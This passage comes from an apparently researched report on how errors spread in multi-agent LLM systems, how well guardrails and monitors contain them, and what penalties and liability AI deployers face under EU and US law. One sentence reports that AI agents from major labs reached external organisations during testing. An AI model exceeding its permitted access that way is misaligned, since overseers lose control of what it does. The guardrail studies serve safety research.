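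Studies of naturally occurring failures avoid the problem of artificial errors. An early example was *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. Patel and colleagues report that it drew on more than 1,600 runs in seven frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, covering poor system design, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking. A single agent often did better than a team using the same model. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all the failures.

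Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents notice an error and recover. The results suggest that many failing systems already have the information they need to catch the error.

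Whether a team of agents makes more errors than one agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures this partly by dividing the team's error rate by a single agent's. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports that the earlier study covered 180 configurations and that teams did up to 80.9% better on tasks that agents could split up and do in parallel, but 39–70% worse on tasks with sequential steps.

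*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes larger "error amplification" figures, of 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. A team can fail 17 times as often as a single agent only where the single agent fails less than 6% of the time, so the first figure cannot apply to teams generally. The comparison suggests that a coordinator who checks the work can contain many errors, although Xie's results show that a mistaken coordinator can do a lot of damage.

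### What message checks prevent and what they cost

Xie and colleagues built a guardrail that checks each message before other agents receive it. It splits the message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It lets matching claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender for rewriting. After a set number of failed rewrites, it removes the claim from the message.

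The guardrail has three settings for claims it can neither confirm nor contradict. The fast setting labels them as uncertain and sends them on. The balanced setting looks them up if they come from an influential agent, such as the coordinator, and the strict setting looks up all of them.

On average, every setting kept the planted error out of the final output in at least 89% of runs. That average includes tests in which the researchers disguised the error to make it more convincing. The guardrail did better on plain errors, which are closer to the accidental mistakes that concern a hospital. The table averages the results for plain errors over three frameworks, with 120 runs of each, and includes three simpler checks for comparison. Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, are a rough measure of cost.

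| Type of check | Error kept out of final output | Output also usable | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim, fast | 97% | 95% | 20,000 |
| Claim-by-claim, balanced | 98% | 96% | 30,000 |
| Claim-by-claim, strict | 97% | 95% | 55,000 |
| Each agent reviews its own message | 85% | 83% | 13,000 |
| Block whole messages judged unsafe | 98% | 31% | 22,000 |
| Restrict which agent may act next | 93% | 46% | 14,000 |

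Blocking whole messages prevented as many errors as any other approach, but it ruined more than two-thirds of the runs. An organisation that counted only prevented errors would rate this check highly, but its staff would probably soon switch it off. The strict setting also seems inefficient against plain errors, since it used almost three times as many tokens as the fast one and prevented no more of them.

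Checking also takes time. Across all the tests, including those with disguised errors, usable runs averaged 150 seconds on the fast setting and 218 seconds on the strict one. In a separate comparison, runs without a check took about 41 seconds.

The benefit of the check depended on how vulnerable the system was without it. In MetaGPT, plain errors reached about 21% of final outputs without a check and 4% with the fast check. This reduction of about four-fifths is close to the three-quarters assumed for the €2 million guardrail in the economic examples. In AutoGen, another of the frameworks, plain errors almost never reached the final output even without a check, so there was little to prevent. A regulator that required the same guardrail in both would therefore prevent far more of these errors in MetaGPT than in AutoGen.

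Detection alone did almost nothing to contain errors. When the researchers kept detection but turned off the guardrail's power to block or return a claim, it contained the error in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no guardrail, and used far more tokens. These runs seem to have used the harder, disguised errors, so the gap might be smaller for plain mistakes. But the finding fits the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, in which agents noticed problems and carried on, and the drug alerts that clinicians dismiss. An organisation that pays for monitoring without giving it the power to stop anything may gain very little safety.

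### Spare routes, reviewers and repairs

Changing how agents connect can prevent failures that a better model cannot. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests on teams of agents, comparing sequential, hierarchical and flat structures. In 15,882 of the tests, they successfully introduced a communication fault, such as a late, incomplete, corrupted or missing message. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53% of their tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams each completed about 3%.

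Almost all of this advantage came when the fault disrupted the passing of evidence to the agent that checks or decides. In the flat structure, that agent could often get the evidence by another route. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19–27% of the runs that had failed, while switching to a different language model rescued only 0.2–4.5%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tests how agents cope when their software tools fail, and its subtitle states a similar conclusion, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

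Xie's model seems to imply the opposite, since more connections raise ρ and make errors spread faster. Both can be right because connections carry evidence as well as errors. Extra connections help when information goes missing but can hurt when it is false. In Yu's tests, for example, the accuracy of a heavily connected "mesh" of agents fell from 38% to 8% when all of them received the same false information. A designer has to know whether missing or false information is more likely before choosing a structure.

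Missing information can also be hard to notice. About a fifth of the failures in Zhou's tests gave no immediate warning, and the share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. The remaining text still looked complete, so the next agent accepted it. In the hospital, a summary that omitted a patient's kidney disease would be harder to catch than one that never arrived.

Adding a reviewer to catch errors can make matters worse if the reviewer is weak. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested a pipeline in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works through the problem and a critic decides the final answer. He tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now superseded, on 673 multiple-choice questions.

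On the programming questions, the score depended almost entirely on which model was the critic. Gemini alone scored 99%, and so did every simple pipeline that ended with Gemini. When Gemini was the planner and executor but GPT-4o was the critic, the score fell to 72%, so GPT-4o must have replaced many right answers with wrong ones.

Barrak then added a structured handoff, in which the system validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. The same pipeline's accuracy rose to 98%. The largest gain was 36 percentage points, for an all-Claude pipeline. On formal logic questions, however, the handoff changed accuracy by less than four points in either direction. The large gains may have come partly from fixing misunderstandings about format, which would explain why they did not carry over to questions where the reasoning was hard.

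A reviewer is more useful if it has information that the other agents lack or have ignored. Looking back at the failures in their sample, Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence was one of the controls that could have helped in most of them. That judgement does not show how often such a reviewer would have succeeded.

Yu and colleagues tested their model without planting errors. They used it to pick one agent in each workflow and gave that agent documents retrieved for the task. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and token use rose by 16%. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens and made little difference to accuracy on the two newer Qwen models.

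Wang and colleagues estimated that returning an agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also does not undo what it has already done elsewhere, and they cite research in which restored agents repeated payments. A hospital agent with the same weakness might order a drug twice.

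Wang and colleagues also found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This fallback was worse than stopping, because a clinician could not tell such an answer from a real one unless the system marked it.

None of these experiments measured the effects of human approval. The closest evidence is research on clinicians overriding drug alerts, which concerns older software. Reid and colleagues cite an international scientific assessment that found agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. Estimates of how many bad actions a human approver would stop, and how many good ones they would delay, are still mostly guesswork.

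### Shared models and shared errors

Many of these remedies assume that agents make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested what happens when agents share the same false information, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When only one agent received false information, accuracy fell by about 2–4 percentage points on average across six workflows. When every agent that read the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16–27 points. The largest model's accuracy fell by at least 21 points in every workflow, including those in which agents voted or debated. A workflow that remains accurate with one faulty agent may therefore give little protection against a fault that all its agents share.

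Voting among AI agents prevents fewer errors when the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents answer the same question, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, which is why Patel and colleagues at the AI company Lyzr recommend voting as a way to reach very high reliability. But if one-fifth of each agent's errors are mistakes that all five make together, the majority is wrong at least 1% of the time, about nine times as often. Adding more agents of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

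Copies of the same model seem to share many errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents using the same model on 50 questions. At that level, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A group of ten got 67.6% of the questions right, while a single agent got 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

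Models from different companies may share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between their errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes evidence from 2022 that separate systems built on shared pre-trained components tend to fail the same individuals.

The forecasting result probably exaggerates the danger, though. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 30% chance, their errors will be identical whether or not it happens, even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, which would also make their forecasts agree.

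*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. A single correlation also cannot show why models agree. Every model might misread a prescription because the scan is illegible, in which case the hospital needs a better scanner and a second supplier would not help. But if the models all learned the same wrong abbreviation, a different kind of check could help.

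A hospital or bank would be unwise to assume that a second AI model is an independent check. A fixed dose limit, a calculation by ordinary software or a fresh measurement from the patient is less likely to repeat the first model's mistake.

### From the laboratory to a hospital or power grid

The experiments mostly used exam questions, trivia and data analysis, where a researcher can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Reid and colleagues note that agents do best in this kind of work because errors show up early, and they name programming as the main example. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result. In medicine, a wrong dose can look reasonable on screen and harm the patient days later. Xie's guardrail could look up doubtful claims in a knowledge base that the researchers had prepared. A hospital would need a knowledge base that contained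 the right dose for each patient, given that patient's combination of illnesses.

Most of the experiments also began with a planted error, so they measure what happens after a mistake, not how often mistakes occur. A hospital needs to know both. The medical agent MIRA gave a wrong numeric dose in about one prescription in 43. If a check stopped four-fifths of those errors, as the fast check did with plain errors in MetaGPT, about one prescription in 210 would still have the wrong dose. Nobody has shown that the check would work as well on prescriptions, and a busy hospital would find even that rate unacceptable.

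Laboratory results could also overstate the danger. The experimental teams had no pharmacist to call and no older ordering software with its own dose limits. Hospitals and power companies have many such defences, and an error has to get past all of them.

A two-minute delay might be acceptable for a discharge letter, but protective equipment on a power grid has to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Any guardrail on an AI system acting that fast would have to be a fixed limit set in advance, because neither a second language model nor a human could respond in time.

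Finally, the researchers controlled every agent in their experiments and could read every message. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. A power company can check what its own agents send, but it may be unable to inspect the agents of the generators, traders and large customers whose decisions affect the same grid.

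## The penalties and liability that AI deployers face in law and in practice

No authority can yet fine a hospital, bank or power company under the EU AI Act for running a high-risk AI system without guardrails, because the relevant duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The legal risk to deployers today comes mostly from older law, chiefly negligence, product liability and regulators' power to suspend a permit. The sums awarded vary widely. A Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over one crash, and a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 over a chatbot's wrong answer.

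### Maximum fines under the EU AI Act

The Act's guardrail duties cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, emergency triage and safety in the supply of electricity. It can also be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices. The hospital's ordering agent would probably qualify on this second ground, since software that guides treatment usually counts as a medical device.

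Article 99 of the EU AI Act does not name the guardrail duties individually. It sets a maximum fine for breaching Article 16, which makes providers responsible for all the technical requirements, and for breaching Article 26, which covers deployers. In both cases the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €1 billion faces these ceilings:

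| Duty | Who owes it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Provider | €30 million |
| Build in automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider | €30 million |
| Let people oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Provider | €30 million |
| Make the system accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) | Provider | €30 million |
| Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs (Article 26) | Deployer | €30 million |
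| Give authorities correct information | Either | €10 million |
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Either | €70 million |

Some of these duties correspond closely to the main types of guardrail. Article 14 provides for a stop button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state, and Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans. A deployer with reason to think a system is dangerous must suspend it. However, the Act does not require a hard limit or an independent check for any particular action. Article 9 largely leaves that choice to the provider, who may rely on human approval instead.

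The maximum fine is the same for a missing log as for an agent that nobody can stop, so the actual fine depends heavily on how authorities use their discretion. They must consider the harm, the firm's size, any money it saved by breaking the rule, and the technical and organisational measures it had in place. A firm with good guardrails may therefore receive a lower fine even when one of them fails.

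With inspections one year in ten, the earlier example required a fine of €20 million. The €30 million ceiling is higher, but it is enough only if authorities usually impose more than two-thirds of it.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to most fines on "small mid-cap" firms, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For such a firm with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fine for a missing guardrail fell from €15 million to €4.5 million. A €15 million fine might have bankrupted some of these firms. But small firms are also the most likely to be judgment-proof, so the lower maximums weaken fines for the same firms against which liability is already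 weakest.

The amendments also strengthened part of the enforcement system by making the European Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as an agent that an AI lab builds on its own language model. National authorities remain responsible for most deployers and for some systems that already have a specialised supervisor.

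The AI Office can charge a firm up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that the firm defies a decision, so it could not pay once and carry on without the guardrail. For the firm with €1 billion in turnover, the charge would be up to about €137,000 a day. At that rate, the total would exceed the €30 million maximum fine in a little over seven months.

A provider under investigation can also offer commitments, such as adding an independent check on its agent's outputs. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case, then fine the provider if it breaks them. This may be the most direct way the Act uses the threat of a penalty to produce a specific guardrail. Because the AI Office can reopen the case, the provider has a reason to install a guardrail that works.

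### Delays and exemptions in the 2026 amendments

The guardrail duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it was published on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

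The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason, since a firm cannot easily comply with a duty to be "robust" before anyone has defined the term, and national authorities could not inspect firms before they were set up. But the delay gave competitors 16 to 24 more months, which may make firms that prepared early less willing to do so for the next deadline.

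Systems that reach the market before the new dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system once a single unit is on the market. A provider that sells its ordering agent to one hospital in July 2028 can keep selling the same design to two hundred others without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

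This rule gives providers a reason to release a system early and avoid changing its design afterwards. A provider that wanted to add a check between the reading agent and the ordering agent might worry that authorities would consider it a significant change and apply every requirement. This incentive may not last long, because providers often replace an agent's language model, and few could present that as a minor change.

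The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether many systems count as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the provider decides what that purpose is. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance do not qualify.

Suppose a power company uses an agent to balance supply and demand at the lowest cost. The agent's provider could describe it as an efficiency tool, but a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, as cutting off a hospital's electricity presumably would. The amendment therefore probably excludes fewer dangerous systems than the new definition suggests, but it gives providers more room to argue that their systems are excluded.

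The Act has mostly excluded vehicles from the start. It leaves the guardrail duties for AI in cars, trains and aircraft to sector law, so the fines in Article 99 do not apply to a carmaker whose driver-assistance system lacks human oversight. The amendments treat industrial machinery the same way and require the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. They also let the Commission lift individual AI Act duties for other products, such as medical devices, where sector law protects people at least as well.

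### Strict liability for software in Europe

The new strict liability rules for software in the EU's Product Liability Directive could affect AI providers before the AI Act does. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), they cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones.

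The directive's most important changes may be those that help victims prove their case. Without access to the agents' logs, the overdosed patient in the hospital example has little chance of showing what went wrong. Under the directive, the patient needs only enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a note recording 5.0 and an order for 50. A court can then order the provider to hand over relevant evidence and to present it in a form the patient's lawyers can understand.

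A court will presume that the agent was defective if the provider fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent breached mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A court may also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be true. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence of its own. That could be very hard without logs, so the directive gives providers a reason to keep them even before the AI Act's logging duty begins.

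The delay to the AI Act also weakens the directive. Once the Act's guardrail requirements apply, a breach of them should help a victim establish a defect, but until then a patient cannot cite a missing stop button as a breach.

Providers may also have a "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This could matter a great deal for language models, whose failures often surprise their developers. But a court might reject the defence for a failure that ordinary testing would have revealed, such as a misread decimal point. Jones Day reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany and Sweden plan to keep it. A provider might therefore be liable for a defect in Finland but not in Germany.

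The directive also lets victims claim for medically recognised psychological injury and the destruction of personal data. It removes the €500 threshold for property damage and the caps on compensation for personal injury. Removing the caps matters for correlated failures, because the law would no longer limit the total compensation owed by a provider whose agent injured patients in two hundred hospitals.

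Member states are adopting the directive slowly. By August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Two months earlier, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) had listed only Hungary as finished. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has written it into national law, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to sue under the old rules.

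Countries are also adopting slightly different versions of the directive. Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which could make the rule easier for victims to use. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, so courts may have to decide.

The directive mostly applies to manufacturers, importers and others who supply the product. A hospital that only uses the agent is not normally liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies the agent could become liable as its manufacturer. A cautious hospital might therefore leave the agent unmodified, even when its pharmacists want to add a check. The safest option would be a guardrail outside the agent, such as the dose limits in the hospital's existing ordering software.

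Claims against deployers in the EU depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make these claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. A bank customer who loses savings because of an AI agent's mistake must usually rely on a contract or on national law, and has to prove the bank's fault without the proposed presumption.

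Interest in such a law revived in 2026, after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached external organisations during testing. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament concerned about gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. The AI Act does not provide compensation, however, so the two positions partly concern different problems.

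### Negligence, product liability and state penalties in the United States

American victims of AI accidents mostly rely on each state's general law. A patient could sue the hospital for negligence, or the AI provider for selling a defective product. Courts readily apply product liability to a car and its software, but they have disagreed for years about whether software alone is a product.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in its appeal, sets out the two tests Florida courts use for product defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. An agent that reads 5.0 as 50 would probably fail this test. Under the risk-utility test, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not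 reasonably safe without it.

Under the risk-utility test, the patient's lawyers could argue that a guardrail setting a maximum dose for each drug would have been a cheap alternative design. Florida judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it, so a provider can more easily defend leaving out a guardrail that hardly anyone uses yet. Once several competitors have adopted the guardrail, the remaining firms are more exposed to liability. Product liability may therefore do more to spread existing guardrails than to encourage companies to invent new ones.

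Deployers have had little success blaming the AI. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and in 2024 ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it does human employees. A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, although Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves.

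These cases concerned information and money, and neither binds an American court, but the German reasoning could matter to hospitals. Courts may give little weight to a warning such as "a clinician should verify all outputs" if the vendor or hospital relying on it knows that clinicians rarely have time to verify them.

State AI laws add only small penalties. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the law caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. For damage above $1 billion, the cap is less than 0.1% of the loss. It limits only what the state can collect for breaches of the law, so victims can still sue for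 damages.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar purpose and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version with maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Both states' laws apply to a few large developers, so they put no direct pressure on a hospital or power company that uses AI.

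Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless think California was right to put transparency ahead of liability. They expect that heavier liability would often lead companies and their insurers to adopt "symbolic safeguards" that reduce the risk of a lawsuit without making AI safer. Incident reports would help regulators learn which safeguards work. This argument is strongest for new and poorly understood risks, and weaker for errors such as a wrong drug dose, because hospitals have known for decades which checks help.

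The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain valid unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The uncertainty may still lead some companies to postpone spending on compliance.

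### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. The victims' lawyers had offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

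The case was largely about missing guardrails. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have had three more safety features:

- geofencing, which would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The Chamber of Commerce objects that these features were not standard in 2019 and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's controls. It also warns that braking for obstacles outside the lane would cause false alarms, and that a car stopping for no reason could cause a crash behind it. The Chamber argues that companies will add no safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added several more. Geistfeld's "perfection tax" is a related worry.

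The argument about false alarms is reasonable and resembles the experience with hard-stop drug alerts. The argument about industry practice is less convincing for the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a Cadillac whose driver-assistance system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver. These limits were uncommon, but General Motors had shown they were practical. It is harder to say whether they would have prevented this crash, since a driver can still press the accelerator after the system has switched off.

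Tesla's marketing seems to have been important to the punitive damages. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, explains that the judge let the jury consider punitive damages because the marketing, together with testimony about design and warnings, could show that Tesla consciously disregarded known risks. A company in Tesla's position could reduce its exposure to such damages by changing its advertising, which costs much less than redesigning a car.

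The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would cut Tesla's total from $243 million to about $170 million.

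Punitive damages greatly strengthen the incentive. The jury put the victims' total losses at about $129 million. Tesla would pay 33% of that with compensation alone, 188% with the full punitive award, and about 132% if the punitive award is limited. Compensation alone would fall short of the two-thirds at which the company in the earlier example bought its guardrail, but the total with either punitive award would exceed it.

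But few crashes lead to such a verdict. Fortune reports that courts had dismissed many similar cases against Tesla and that the company had settled others. If one comparable crash in three led to a verdict of this size and the others cost Tesla nothing, Tesla would pay on average about 63% of the harm.

Such verdicts are rare partly because companies can withhold evidence. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Tesla described its failure to produce the evidence earlier as a mistake, although Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Without the researcher, the jury might have seen a much weaker case. The disclosure rules in the EU's new directive address this problem, provided that courts can tell when a company is withholding evidence.

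Later cases have had mixed results. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a September 2026 settlement over a 2023 crash into a parked fire truck. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a court threw out an order allowing Californian customers to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. Group claims matter because a customer who feels misled about a feature can rarely afford to sue a carmaker alone.

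There is little sign that the verdict itself produced a guardrail. Tesla had already strengthened Autopilot's driver-attention warnings in a recall of about two million vehicles in December 2023, after the federal road safety regulator investigated. In February 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence after the company stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there. The name change may make some drivers more careful, but it adds no technical safeguard to the cars.

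Liability can also lead companies to try to change the law. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and restricted punitive damages against them. It died in committee in March 2026, but legislators can reintroduce it. Electrek reports that a lobbying firm had recently registered to represent Tesla on this subject. For a company facing many similar cases, such a law could save more money than any single guardrail.

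### Cruise and the loss of a permit

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, paid fines far smaller than the Tesla verdict but was hurt much more than Tesla was. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

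Three authorities eventually penalised Cruise, mainly for failing to fully disclose the dragging. The California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, the federal road safety regulator fined it $1.5 million, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to the Justice Department, for a total of about $2.1 million. News reports put its settlement with the pedestrian at between $8 million and $12 million.

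Losing its permits was far more serious for Cruise. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permission to run cars without a driver. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

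The crash led Cruise to recall all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and add a guardrail, changing the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. The timing suggests that the suspension and the prospect of losing public trust mattered more than the fines, which came at least seven months later. But Cruise's engineers might have fixed such an obvious fault without outside pressure.

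This guardrail protected almost nobody in the end, because the robotaxi service never returned at scale. Its withdrawal may have been a loss for the public if the cars would have become safer than human drivers. The threat of losing a permit is powerful because a company cannot treat the loss as an ordinary expense, but that severity also makes it a blunt penalty.

### Other fines and settlements

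Other American cases over AI have involved undisclosed settlements or no payment at all.

| Company and AI system | What went wrong | Money | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, facial recognition in pharmacies | The system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | None | A five-year ban on using it for security, from 2023 |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Texas alleged that the company exaggerated its accuracy | None | Promises in 2024 to disclose how it measures accuracy, and the known risks |
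| Character.AI, companion chatbots | Families blamed the chatbots for harm to teenagers, including suicides | Undisclosed settlements in 2026 | A ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, from November 2025 |

The Character.AI case is the clearest example of a guardrail that followed lawsuits. A mother sued in October 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed. The company announced its ban in October 2025, before it had paid any settlement, but it was also under pressure from a federal inquiry and proposed legislation. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. In both cases, the threat of having to pay seems to have influenced the company well before any court ordered a payment.

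The Pieces case is more relevant to hospitals, since several in Texas were using the company's product to summarise patients' records. The company denied wrongdoing. The agreement may help hospitals to choose products more carefully, which could improve safety, according to De Chiara and colleagues' model. But the agreement did not require anyone to check a summary before a doctor relied on it. The Rite Aid order led to withdrawal of the technology, though the company had already stopped using it in 2020.

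Penalties can also fall on an employee instead of the organisation. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which settled privately with her family. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. If a hospital assigned one nurse to approve hundreds of AI orders, the nurse might likewise take the blame.

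### Ceilings and payments compared

The AI Act has produced no comparable record, and no deployer can yet have paid a fine under it for missing high-risk guardrails. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and about three weeks later it asked some developers about their safety practices. Uuk told Jahangir that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among them. His account of enforcement up to mid-October includes no fines, and Voss has called enforcement too weak.

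Europe therefore has high penalty ceilings but no payments so far, while the United States has low statutory ceilings and an occasional very large verdict. The $243 million award is 243 times SB 53's maximum for a violation and, ignoring exchange rates, eight times the AI Act's ceiling for a firm with €1 billion in turnover. A deployer would consider Europe the more dangerous place to run an AI system without guardrails if it looked only at statutes, but the United States if it looked at payments.

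Authorities have also found it easier to punish false or incomplete statements than missing guardrails. Cruise was fined for what it left out of its reports, and the Texas case concerned a claim about accuracy. An investigator can prove such violations by comparing the statement with the facts, whereas proving that a guardrail was missing requires showing what a reasonable company would have built. That took the victims in the Tesla case more than six years and a jury trial. Companies that report accidents honestly and advertise cautiously can therefore avoid many of the penalties that authorities have imposed so far, even if they add no guardrails.

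## Measured effects of penalties on safety in older industries

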